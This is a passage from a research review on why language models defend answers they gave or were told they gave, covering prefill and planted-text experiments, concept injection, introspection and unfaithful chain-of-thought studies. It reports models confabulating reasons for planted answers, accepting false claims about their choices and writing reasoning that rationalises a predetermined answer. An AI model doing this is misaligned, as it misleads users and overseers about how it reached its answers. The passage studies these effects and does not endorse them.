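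A possible reason is that the bias depends on what the model is doing when it replies. If it has said "b" and the user asks for a final answer, it continues as the speaker who said "b". If the user adds that "b" came from another model, the task becomes a review of someone else's work. A patch in the user's message is also something to review, even if the user adds "you wrote this". On this account, explicit attribution matters mainly when it changes the model's role in the conversation. This fits easily with the wide version of the continuation view, given how assistants behave in training conversations.

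The consistency motive fits the bottom half of the table less well. A person told "you wrote this" about a forgotten essay would probably judge it more kindly. A model may have no reason to accept the same claim, since a user could say it about anything, while role markers are reliable in nearly every conversation it has seen. But Gemma apparently treated "My answer is b" as another model's answer because the user said so, despite the role markers. The consistency motive doesn't explain why a model would accept a user's statement that it didn't write something but reject a statement that it did.

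The studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with attribution. Kumaran and colleagues measured whether Gemma repeated one of two letters, and report the control with another author only for this task. Khullar and colleagues averaged ratings of long pieces of code. A shift of half a point out of ten isn't zero either, and a stated author had a moderate effect in *Who Flips?* (2026). That study gave seven models an argument against their answer, sometimes without an author and sometimes with a clause attributing the argument to the model itself in an earlier session. The clause made every model more likely to give up its answer, by 7.1 percentage points on average, with the largest effects in mid-range models.

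In *Who Flips?*, attributing the opposing side to the model weakened its commitment to its current answer, because that side now had the model's own authority behind it. The paper interprets this as an appeal to self-consistency, but a model that simply regards itself as a better source than an anonymous author would behave the same way. The result does show that words alone can mark a text as the model's own. In Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji's experiment with names, one line about the model's identity reversed its preference, which supports the same conclusion.

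Settling this would require an experiment that places the same patch in either turn and pairs each placement with each of the three statements about its author. The most informative case would be a patch the model wrote, shown in its own turn and followed by the statement that another model had written it. If the ratings fell to the baseline, Kumaran and colleagues' control would hold for code as well as for letters. If they stayed high, something about the text itself would have to be responsible.

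### Familiar text

One such feature is familiarity. A model may favour its own output because it prefers text that it finds probable, whoever wrote it, and its own output is nearly always probable by its own lights. Researchers measure this with perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) ∑ᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and at one tenth it would be 10. Lower values mean less surprising text.

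The idea comes from research on models as judges of other models' writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models evaluate summaries. The models preferred their own summaries and could also recognize them. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text, the preference changed too, which suggests that recognition causes preference. According to Khullar and colleagues, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) then traced the preference to perplexity, since judges gave higher scores to less surprising text. Models' preference for their own writing would then be a side effect of favoring less surprising text, and would extend to any text in a similar style.

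A judge might also favour itself for an even simpler reason, which is that a model that has got a question wrong will tend to prefer an answer with the same mistake, even one from another author. Khullar and colleagues report that Chen, Cen and colleagues (2025), using questions with checkable answers, found that self-preference leads to bad judgements disproportionately where the model is wrong. Studies that let a model choose between its own answer and another model's therefore mix up the effects of better answers, shared mistakes, familiar style and attachment to oneself.

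Experiments that hold the text fixed avoid most of this. GPT-5 rated the same patches in both formats, so any mistake it shared with the author, or any preference for the style, should have affected both ratings. Khullar and colleagues therefore say that stylistic preference can't explain their result.

But the perplexity of a text also depends on what comes before it, because each probability in the formula does. A patch that GPT-5 wrote in reply to a request is very probable in an assistant turn after that request, and may be less so in a user's message, where people paste all kinds of code. So the text could be more familiar in the assistant turn than in the user's message, and more familiar still if the model is its real author, which would match the pattern that Khullar and colleagues found. They don't report perplexities for the two positions, which would show whether the ratings rise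 most for the patches whose perplexity falls most.

Kumaran and colleagues' result is harder to explain in this way. The statement that another model had given the answer came after the answer, so if "My answer is b" stayed in the assistant turn, it was exactly as probable with the statement as without it. Yet adding the statement removed the bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng also found that the preference reversed for some models and datasets when they swapped the labels for where two texts came from. At least in those cases, the label had more effect than the familiarity of the writing.

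If recognition does play a part, most models probably can't report it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models who had written the message just before the question, with the options "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. Only seven chose "you" for their own messages at least ten percentage points more often than for other messages. But all six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant turn. A speaker label can therefore affect a model's response even if the model couldn't reliably say who was speaking when asked directly.

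## Do models accept and explain answers they never gave?

Experimenters can also give people an answer they never chose, but they need a conjuring trick to do it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the other face instead.

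People noticed the swap on the spot in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who mentioned it only in an interview afterward, the total was no more than 26%. People missed the swap about as often when the two faces looked very different as when they looked alike. Unlimited time to choose helped a little, but people still noticed no more than 27% of the swaps between dissimilar faces on the spot. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said the interviews confirmed that participants hadn't noticed the swap and weren't just afraid to say that something odd was going on.

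Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the face they had been handed, such as liking dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were handed looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found a similar effect with jams and teas. They secretly switched the products after people had picked a favourite, and people detected no more than a third of the switches.

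People in choice blindness experiments defend choices they wrongly think they made. This is weak evidence for a consistency motive, because most of them didn't notice any conflict and so had no dissonance to reduce. People also invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choice by differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. So a model's invented reason for an answer doesn't show that the model is attached to that answer.

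### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu ran the choice blindness experiment on both people and models. The task was to read two AI replies and pick the better one, which developers use to train chat systems. For each of fifty people, Wu secretly swapped the replies four times, showing them the one they had rejected and asking why they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps.

Wu had each of 15 models compare two replies, pick one and give its reasons. The user's next message then calmly misstated the choice, for example by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had picked B, and asked the model to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of trials, more often when their original preference was weak. In one pilot conversation, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply unhelpful and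 repetitive, then praised the same reply as focused and clear after the user said the model had preferred it.

This is an easier test than the one Johansson and colleagues gave people, because the model's real choice is still in the transcript. A model only has to reread it. Wu therefore ran a version in which the model's first turn contained only the label of its choice, without any reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six rejected nearly all the false statements either way. The biggest reported rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. (Wu's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits that model but not the typical one.)

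DeepSeek-R1's result is hard to explain by a drive to stand by its choices, because a bare label records the choice as clearly as a label with reasons does. Removing the reasons removed only the argument for the choice. Another part of the experiment also suggests that a model can correct the record without being committed to its choice. When the user reported the choice accurately but pressed the model to change it, the median model among the 13 that Wu could compare gave in 91.4% of the time. Most of these models would correct a user who misreported their choice, but abandon that choice when the user objected to it.

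### Planted preferences

A closer match for the swapped photograph is a transcript in which the model's own turn contains the wrong choice. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 such questions, put each to a model in seven different wordings, and kept only those where the model gave the same answer all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences. The researchers then planted text that argued for the other option in one of three places:

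- In the model's reasoning, which broke off in the middle of a sentence. (Anthropic's software rejects forged reasoning, so for Claude the researchers imitated a reasoning block inside the visible reply.)
- At the start of its reply, where about 25 words committed the model to the wrong option, again breaking off mid-sentence.
- In a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

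The study measured resistance and detection. Resistance means that the model's final answer moves away from the planted option, whether or not it mentions anything strange. Detection means that the model recognizes the text as foreign when asked. To test detection, a further message explained that someone might have inserted text into the model's earlier turns, and told it to answer only "me" or "not me".

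Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the planted texts, depending on where they were, with the highest rate for planted reasoning. It never disowned text that it had written. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of planted texts it disowned and the share of genuine texts it claimed, was therefore 55–68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected planted text.

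These rates depend on the prompt. With the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted reasoning. But warning models about planted text before they replied also made them disown more unaltered text.

Planted answers also had a large effect on what the model said next. Opus 4.5 appears, from the reported figures, to have stuck with the planted option in about two thirds of the cases where the researchers planted a complete earlier reply, although it had chosen the other option seven times out of seven without one. This may not carry over to questions with a right answer, because the planted replies included arguments as well as a choice, and a preference for indie games has low stakes. Still, the result closely resembles choice blindness, since the model accepted a choice it had consistently rejected.

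### Claiming an answer and dropping it

One might expect a model to abandon an answer once it recognizes it as someone else's, and to keep one that it takes to be its own. But detection and resistance came apart in 32–40% of Opus 4.5's trials:

| Where the planted text stood | Disowned the text but kept its answer | Claimed the text but dropped its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% | 36% |
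| At the start of the reply | 28% | 12% | 40% |
| In a complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% | 32% |

The cases where Opus 4.5 claimed the text but dropped its answer are hard to explain under the second view. A model that needs to be consistent should keep answers it believes it gave, but Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference and then said that all the earlier text was its own. Similarly, some people who missed the swap in Wu's and Johansson's experiments gave reasons that suited their original choice, so their original preference still affected what they said. A person might do this from memory, while a model can do it by reading the question again, which produces the same preference as before.

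The opposite mismatch was most common when the planted text was at the start of the reply. On the continuation view, this is because a reply that begins "Blockbuster games offer an unparalleled" is hard to finish with anything except praise for blockbusters, whoever wrote the opening. Opus 4.5 sometimes finished the praise and then added that it would personally lean towards indie games, but more often it gave only the praise.

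Some evidence suggests that models resist planted text more often when they disown it. For planted reasoning, the published figures imply that Opus 4.5 dropped the planted answer in about two thirds of cases where it denied writing the text, and in just under 40% of cases where it said it had written the text. When the planted text began the reply, the model dropped the answer in at most about a fifth of cases, whether or not it disowned the text. However, the researchers asked who had written the text only after the model had given its final answer. Reasoning in favor of blockbusters followed by a final answer of indie games looks suspicious, so the model may have disowned the text because it had already changed its answer.

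Wang and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They had other models change the planted text's style but keep its position and arguments. This raised the odds of disowning the text almost fivefold for Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5. But once the researchers accounted for which option the text supported, the rewording had essentially no effect on resistance. Opus 4.5 was much more likely to disown the reworded text but followed it about as often as the original.

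If the planted answer influenced the model because it seemed to be the model's own, that influence should have weakened as the text looked less like the model's writing. The evidence view predicts the same, because another author's taste in games isn't evidence of the model's. Only the narrow claim of the continuation view, that the answer's content matters and its author doesn't, clearly predicts no change. But Gemma's attachment to a visible answer disappeared when the user said that another model had given it. An unfamiliar style is a weaker signal than such a statement, and the model may not use it unless someone asks about authorship.

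### Style, success and stray formatting

Models don't seem to have a general ability to tell their own text from text written by others. When Wang and colleagues used full transcripts instead of short preferences, Opus 4.5 was the best of the models at recognizing its own attempts at SWE-bench coding problems, but performed close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

Some of this apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the researchers' testing software had accidentally inserted into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 sometimes mentioned these tags when it explained why a message wasn't its own, and attribution rates changed substantially once the researchers removed them.

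Several models, notably Gemini models and GPT-5.2, also treated success as a cue, and were more likely to claim a coding attempt that had worked than one that had failed. People who take credit for success and blame others for failure usually do so to protect their self-esteem, so models might have a similar motive. But a motive to look good is different from a motive to be consistent, and would even work against consistency when an earlier answer turns out to be wrong.

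A model can also claim successes and disown failures because it is inferring who probably wrote them. Suppose one model solves 80% of such problems, another solves 50%, and a transcript is equally likely to come from either. If the attempt failed, the chance that the second model wrote it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. If it succeeded, the chance that the first model wrote it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. The first model would therefore usually be right to claim the successes and disown the failures. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could pair a model with a much stronger one, so that a failed attempt would more likely be the model's own. A model protecting its image would still disown the failures. Neither explanation fits Claude Opus 4.6, which answered "not me" to nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successes.

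All these results come from asking models directly who wrote something. Wang and colleagues also compared original assistant turns with foreign replacements in 2,772 multi-turn conversations. When asked, several of 14 models could tell them apart at well above chance, with Opus 4.6 reaching an AUROC of 0.80. When the user simply asked them to continue, the models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever raised the matter on their own. In an example that the researchers say they picked for effect, a planted turn had the assistant boasting about its crimes, and Opus 4.5 replied that these were "not things I would actually say". Another reader who knew how Claude usually talks could have made the same judgement about character.

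The answer also depends on how the question is asked. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) started a reply for each of ten openly released models, let the model finish it, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models said they had meant 25.3% of these replies. On a slightly different selection of replies, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Qwen3 4B to 75.2% for Gemma 3 4B.

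When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, however, the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not it contained planted text. Qwen3 14B claimed only 12.7% of its planted replies as intended, so it mostly treated them as its own accidents rather than someone else's doing. The figures are hard to interpret because only the opening of each reply was planted, and the models had written the rest.

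### A planted word and the model's earlier activity

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied how a model decides whether a planted word was its own. The user gives Claude a sentence and asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter plants a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. The user then asks whether Claude meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

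A model could do this in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out that "bread" is an unlikely answer, as an outsider would. Or it could check the word against its own earlier computations. While a model reads the sentence, it computes what it is likely to say next, and these intermediate results remain available when it processes later tokens.

Lindsey tested the second possibility by changing the earlier computations without changing the text. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers in every layer. Lindsey recorded these numbers for a prompt about bread and subtracted their average over prompts about other things, which left a pattern that roughly represents "bread". He then added this pattern to the model's numbers for the tokens of the sentence, before the planted answer. Researchers call this concept injection.

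With the pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 often said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In another, it started to explain, then backed away from its own explanation as bizarre. Lindsey still counted replies like the second as acceptance because the model had first called the word intentional.

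He repeated the test with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a planted word. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 call the word an accident less often, but only in layers slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting a random other concept had less effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to interference. Injecting the matching concept later, on the tokens of the question about intention, didn't have a similar effect. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions of the Claude models Lindsey tested, though many others showed smaller ones.

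The injection didn't work during the question, though it should have if it had only made the model more inclined to talk about bread or to approve of the word. This suggests that the model compares the word in its turn with what it had been about to say, and treats a match as a sign that it meant the word. Lindsey suggests that this skill develops because tracking how likely each token was helps predict text.

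A prefill that matches what the model was about to say would pass this check, but an unlikely one would not match the model's earlier activity. Wang and colleagues' rewording result may come from the same kind of check, since a model would assign a lower probability to text in an unfamiliar style.

Reasoning models also invent explanations when an experimenter alters their internal activity. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) made models treat a request for a haiku about a cellphone as a request for one about a quark. When a warning in the prompt named the real topic, the models usually still wrote about the quark, sometimes reasoning that the user must have been confused.

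### Whether this is introspection

Lindsey calls the ability "functional introspective awareness" and stresses that it usually fails. His definition requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate, to depend causally on that state, and not to come from reading its own output. The model also has to represent the state as a state, for example as "a thought about bread", before reporting it. He says his experiments don't show this last part directly.

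In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large openly released models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

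Both models often noticed an injected thought but misidentified it. Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without having access to its content, and then make up the content.

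Some of the detections were also doubtful. Injection made Qwen more willing to say yes to questions that resembled the original. Under one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At other layers, it reported an injected thought in itself more often than it gave any of these other answers, and Lederman and Mahowald regard that difference as evidence of introspection. They have changed their interpretation of the comparison with another model since an earlier version of the paper, so it is still unclear how much that comparison shows.

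They also changed the model's reply to the explanation about injected thoughts. In the original experiment, the model replies "Ok." They replaced this with the name of the concept, so that the model seemed to have said "Bread." for no reason. Neither model took this reply as a sign of an injected thought when there was no injection. When there was one, the planted word helped the models to name the concept much more than it helped them to notice it. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct answers rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. The models apparently worked out what they had been "thinking" partly from what they seemed to have said, much as Bem's theory says that people learn their attitudes from their behaviour.

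These doubts apply only partly to Lindsey's planted-word experiment. An alarm that didn't depend on content couldn't explain why Opus 4.1 accepted the word more often when the concept put into the model matched it than when the concept was random. The doubts do apply to the reasons Opus 4.1 gave, because a researcher had put the concept there and the model made up its story about how the concept came to mind.

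Philosophers disagree about whether to call such abilities introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, which requires a model's report of an internal state to be accurate and caused by that state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which introspection must give more reliable information than an outsider without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation. Lindsey's experiment shows that the model uses information that isn't in the transcript, but not that this makes the model more reliable than an outsider, who could also guess that "bread" was a strange answer to a sentence about something else.

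In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects to the lightweight definition of introspection on three grounds. Introspection needs a subject that lasts through the process, but a language model handles each step of a conversation as a separate event. People who introspect can't be wrong about whose mental state they are reporting, but a model's reports rest on public text that could just as well describe another system. And many systems that clearly don't introspect also monitor their own states, so monitoring alone can't count as introspection.

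Lindsey's result weakens the second objection as Zakharova states it, because the text was the same whether or not Opus 4.1 accepted the word. But it is also a good example of the error she has in mind, since Opus 4.1 treated something a researcher had put there as its own intention. A model can check an answer against what it was about to say, but it seldom does so without being asked. That matters more for explaining why models defend answers than whether the check counts as introspection.

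### What acceptance and disavowal imply

All three views predict that models will usually accept planted answers. An explanation is the natural continuation after a claim and a request for reasons. A model that treats its earlier answer as evidence should normally trust the role markers, because they are nearly always right about who wrote what. A model with a need to be consistent would defend an answer it took to be its own. So acceptance alone doesn't favour any of the three views, however odd the reasons a model invents.

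Disavowal is more informative, because the second view requires the model to tell its own answers from ones it didn't give. The experiments show that some models can do this, at least when a question prompts them. But a model that needs to be consistent should also keep an answer while it seems to be its own and drop it when it doesn't. Opus 4.5 dropped many answers that it claimed, and it followed the texts it was more likely to disown as often as it followed the rest. If it has such a need, the need is weak for preferences of this kind.

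The evidence view can explain how models decide whether to disown a text, since they use its style, its success and how well it matches their predictions as clues to who wrote it. It has more trouble explaining why they keep following the text when those clues suggest that someone else wrote it. For half-finished replies, at least, models' tendency to continue an unfinished sentence seems to explain this better.

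These cues don't help a model much when the mistake is its own. GPT-4 wrote "9677 is not prime" itself, so the sentence matches both its style and its earlier predictions, and a check against either would correctly conclude that the answer is its own. A planted error is usually easier to disown than a genuine one. If recognizing a text as foreign makes a model less likely to defend it, experiments with prefills will tend to underestimate how firmly models stick to their own mistakes.

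## Does the defence depend on the answer being written down?

When GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, the words "not prime" were already in its reply. On the continuation view, it gave a false factor because a factor usually follows those words. But many models now reason first and answer last. Suppose such a model is asked whether 91 is prime, writes four lines of reasoning and ends with "Yes". While it writes those lines, the transcript contains no answer. If the lines justify a "Yes" that the model had reached before it started writing, the written answer can't have caused the justification.

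A model can have an unwritten answer because it computes much more than it prints. After it reads the question about 91, its activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token) may already favour "Yes". They depend only on the text and the weights, so conditioning in the broad sense still covers everything that happens. But a defence of an unwritten answer would rule out the narrower explanation that a model defends an answer because it is on the page and something has to follow it.

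Defending an unwritten answer wouldn't show a motive to be consistent either. A person can see at a glance that a story about an iPhone in 1945 is wrong, and find the words to explain it afterwards, without any such motive.

### Reasoning that comes too late to matter

An early test, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), changes only the text. Researchers cut a model's chain of thought short after each sentence and looked at the answer it would give from there. If the answer after two sentences is already the final one, the remaining sentences probably did nothing to produce it. The researchers call such reasoning post-hoc, but add that it can still be faithful, because a model may reach an answer at once and then write down the considerations that actually led to it.

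Another test is to ask the question with and without a chain of thought and see if the answer changes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that the answer mostly stays the same when the model starts with a strong belief, and that unfaithful reasoning is more common when its belief is weak. So unnecessary reasoning and misleading reasoning tend to appear on different questions. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning also predicts the most distortion where the evidence is mixed. But a weak belief often means that the model knows little about the subject, which leads to bad explanations with or without a motive.

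### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for models' answers in their activations. They used five fairly small, openly released models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

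They then built a linear probe, which is a simple formula for reading one piece of information off a model's activations. They took 500 questions, sorted them by the answer that the model eventually gave, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". The probe predicted the answer to a new question from how closely the model's activations on that question lined up with w. The options A and B came in random order, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the letter.

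They tested the probe on another 500 questions per task, using AUROC to measure how well it separated the questions a model went on to answer "yes" from those it answered "no". The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, and the other columns are averages.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Answers that change when "..." replaces the reasoning | Answers that change when misleading reasoning replaces it |
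|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 6% | 32% |

On tasks where reasoning hardly improves the answers, the probe predicts them almost perfectly before the reasoning begins. It does worst on logical deduction, probably because the models work out part of the answer while they write.

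Cox and colleagues call what the probe finds a "pre-committed answer", which may be too strong a name. When they checked which words the direction for anachronisms corresponds to, "impossible" was among the top ones for several models. They conclude that the probe picks up a general concept like this one rather than anything like "my answer is A". After processing a passage about an iPhone at Iwo Jima, a model apparently represents the scene as impossible, and its answer can be predicted from that. This shows that the model has the information for its answer early, but not that it is committed to that answer.

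The last two columns come from 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, most answers stayed the same, so the models seldom needed what they had written. (This doesn't prove that the answer was fixed at the colon. A model goes through all its layers again for every later token and could work out the answer there, which may be why answers on logical deduction rarely changed even though the probe did poorly.)

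For the last column, GPT-5 edited each chain of thought slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, the models then followed the edited text over their unwritten answer in about two thirds of cases, although the probe could read that answer almost perfectly in advance. On social acceptability, they usually kept the unwritten answer. If models strongly tended to stand by answers they had settled on internally, a few altered words shouldn't have changed their answers so often.

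### Pushing a model towards the other answer

A probe could detect something that correlates with the answer but has no effect on it. To test for an effect, Cox and colleagues used steering. They added a direction w to the activations, as Lindsey did with "bread", but at every token the model wrote. If x is the list of activations at a token, the steered version is x + αw, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets whether the push is towards "yes" or "no". They steered models away from answers the models had got right.

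The answers often flipped, and the reasoning before the flipped answer is what matters for defended errors. In one example about sport, the unsteered model began with a true premise and answered correctly, while the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In another, Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

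In hallucination snowballing, GPT-4 wrote a wrong answer and then a false claim to support it. In the Messi case, the steered model wrote the false claim before the wrong answer, so the written answer can't have prompted the claim.

Strong steering in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes/no questions would flip half its answers, so a flip rate of 50% means little by itself. As a control, the researchers steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to w, and the flip rate generally levelled off at around 50%. Steering along w did better than the control for every model and task. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random steering affected these larger models less.

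The quality of the flipped replies is a weaker point. GPT-5-mini judged whether each one contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. To check the judge, Cox and colleagues had it label 200 of these replies a second time, and it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. In its first round on those 200:

- 47 replies invented a false premise from which the wrong answer did follow.
- 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.
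- 108 had both faults.
- 5 passed as sound, which must be a mistake, since every answer was wrong.

More than half of the replies in the sample were muddled, and their share rose with the strength of the push. Cox and colleagues cite the coherent inventions as evidence that the models could still reason. This is fair for those replies, but they make up less than a quarter of the sample.

The steering also continued until the final answer, so it may have acted directly on the last word, which would be enough to explain the lime example. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final sentence. A direct effect on the last word wouldn't explain the Messi example so easily, because there the steering changed the premises too.

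*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, presented at the same conference, extends the result to multiple-choice questions and three families of models. It locates a "correctness direction" at the end of each answer option, which encodes whether the model treats the option as right. Steering along this direction led models to make up a chain of thought supporting the chosen option. The researchers found less post-hoc reasoning on multi-step mathematics, which is consistent with the probes' weak performance on logical deduction.

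It is unclear whether any of this applies to today's reasoning models. Cox and colleagues tested one, gpt-oss 20B. The probe did considerably worse than in the other models on everything except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on the reasoning they write out.

### The same answer to opposite questions

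Steering and doctoring a chain of thought are both artificial interventions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models justify a predetermined answer when nobody interferes. They asked pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations and told the model to think step by step before answering.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 replies, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it answered "No" in 126 of 200. One of these replies argued that the two places are on different continents, so neither is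 south of the other in any meaningful sense. Either argument looks acceptable alone, but the first implies that the answer to the second question is "Yes".

The full test had 4,834 such pairs, on subjects like film release dates and book lengths, with ten replies to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model had to do at least 50 percentage points better on one version than on the other. Its answers across that group of questions had to lean towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5%. And the right answer to the version it did worse on had to go against that lean.

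| Model | Pairs that met the conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before assistant training) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Models that reason at length generally did better, but the trend was uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking did worse than its predecessor, although the two were about equally accurate. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 also made it slightly worse, because it sometimes kept reasoning until it made up grounds for a "Yes" or a "No" where it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

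The comparison between the two Llama models bears on the second view. The model with no assistant training showed the pattern at least as often as a later model that had been trained as an assistant, so that training doesn't seem necessary for it. The lean towards "Yes" or "No" also depends on the type of question. It is hard to see this lean as loyalty to an earlier answer, because the model hasn't given one when a conversation starts.

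### What else could produce the contradictions

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge one rival explanation. Changing the order of the two names might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might honestly lead it to different answers. In about half of the contradictory pairs, the model did cite different facts in the two versions, such as two release dates for one film, while making otherwise similar arguments. Different recall could explain these pairs, but not the roughly 18% in which the model cited the same facts and changed only its argument, as Gemini did with the hemispheres. (Both figures are medians over the eight models with at least 30 contradictory pairs.) The researchers also found that, before the reasoning starts, a model's activations partly encode which way it leans.

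Ambiguous questions are another possible cause of the contradictions. Earlier versions of the paper by Arcuschin and colleagues reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell to the present 0.04% to 13.5% because they filtered out ambiguous pairs more effectively. They estimate that around 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous. That is higher than the contradiction rates of the best models, so those models' few contradictions may not be rationalizations, but ambiguity can't explain the 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

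Chance explains a little of the effect. When the researchers collected 100 replies per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified. Letting models answer "N/A" reduced the rate slightly for most of them, so being forced to choose isn't the main cause either.

A second experiment in the same paper tested whether written solutions with correct final answers justify those answers, using problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed to have made a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only n = 1 works. In a new conversation it judged the same step to be invalid, as GPT-4 did with its factors.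 When the researchers had models re-solve problems where this had happened, 65% of the new solutions also contained an illogical shortcut, compared with 18.8% in general, so some problems seem more likely than others to lead to shortcuts.

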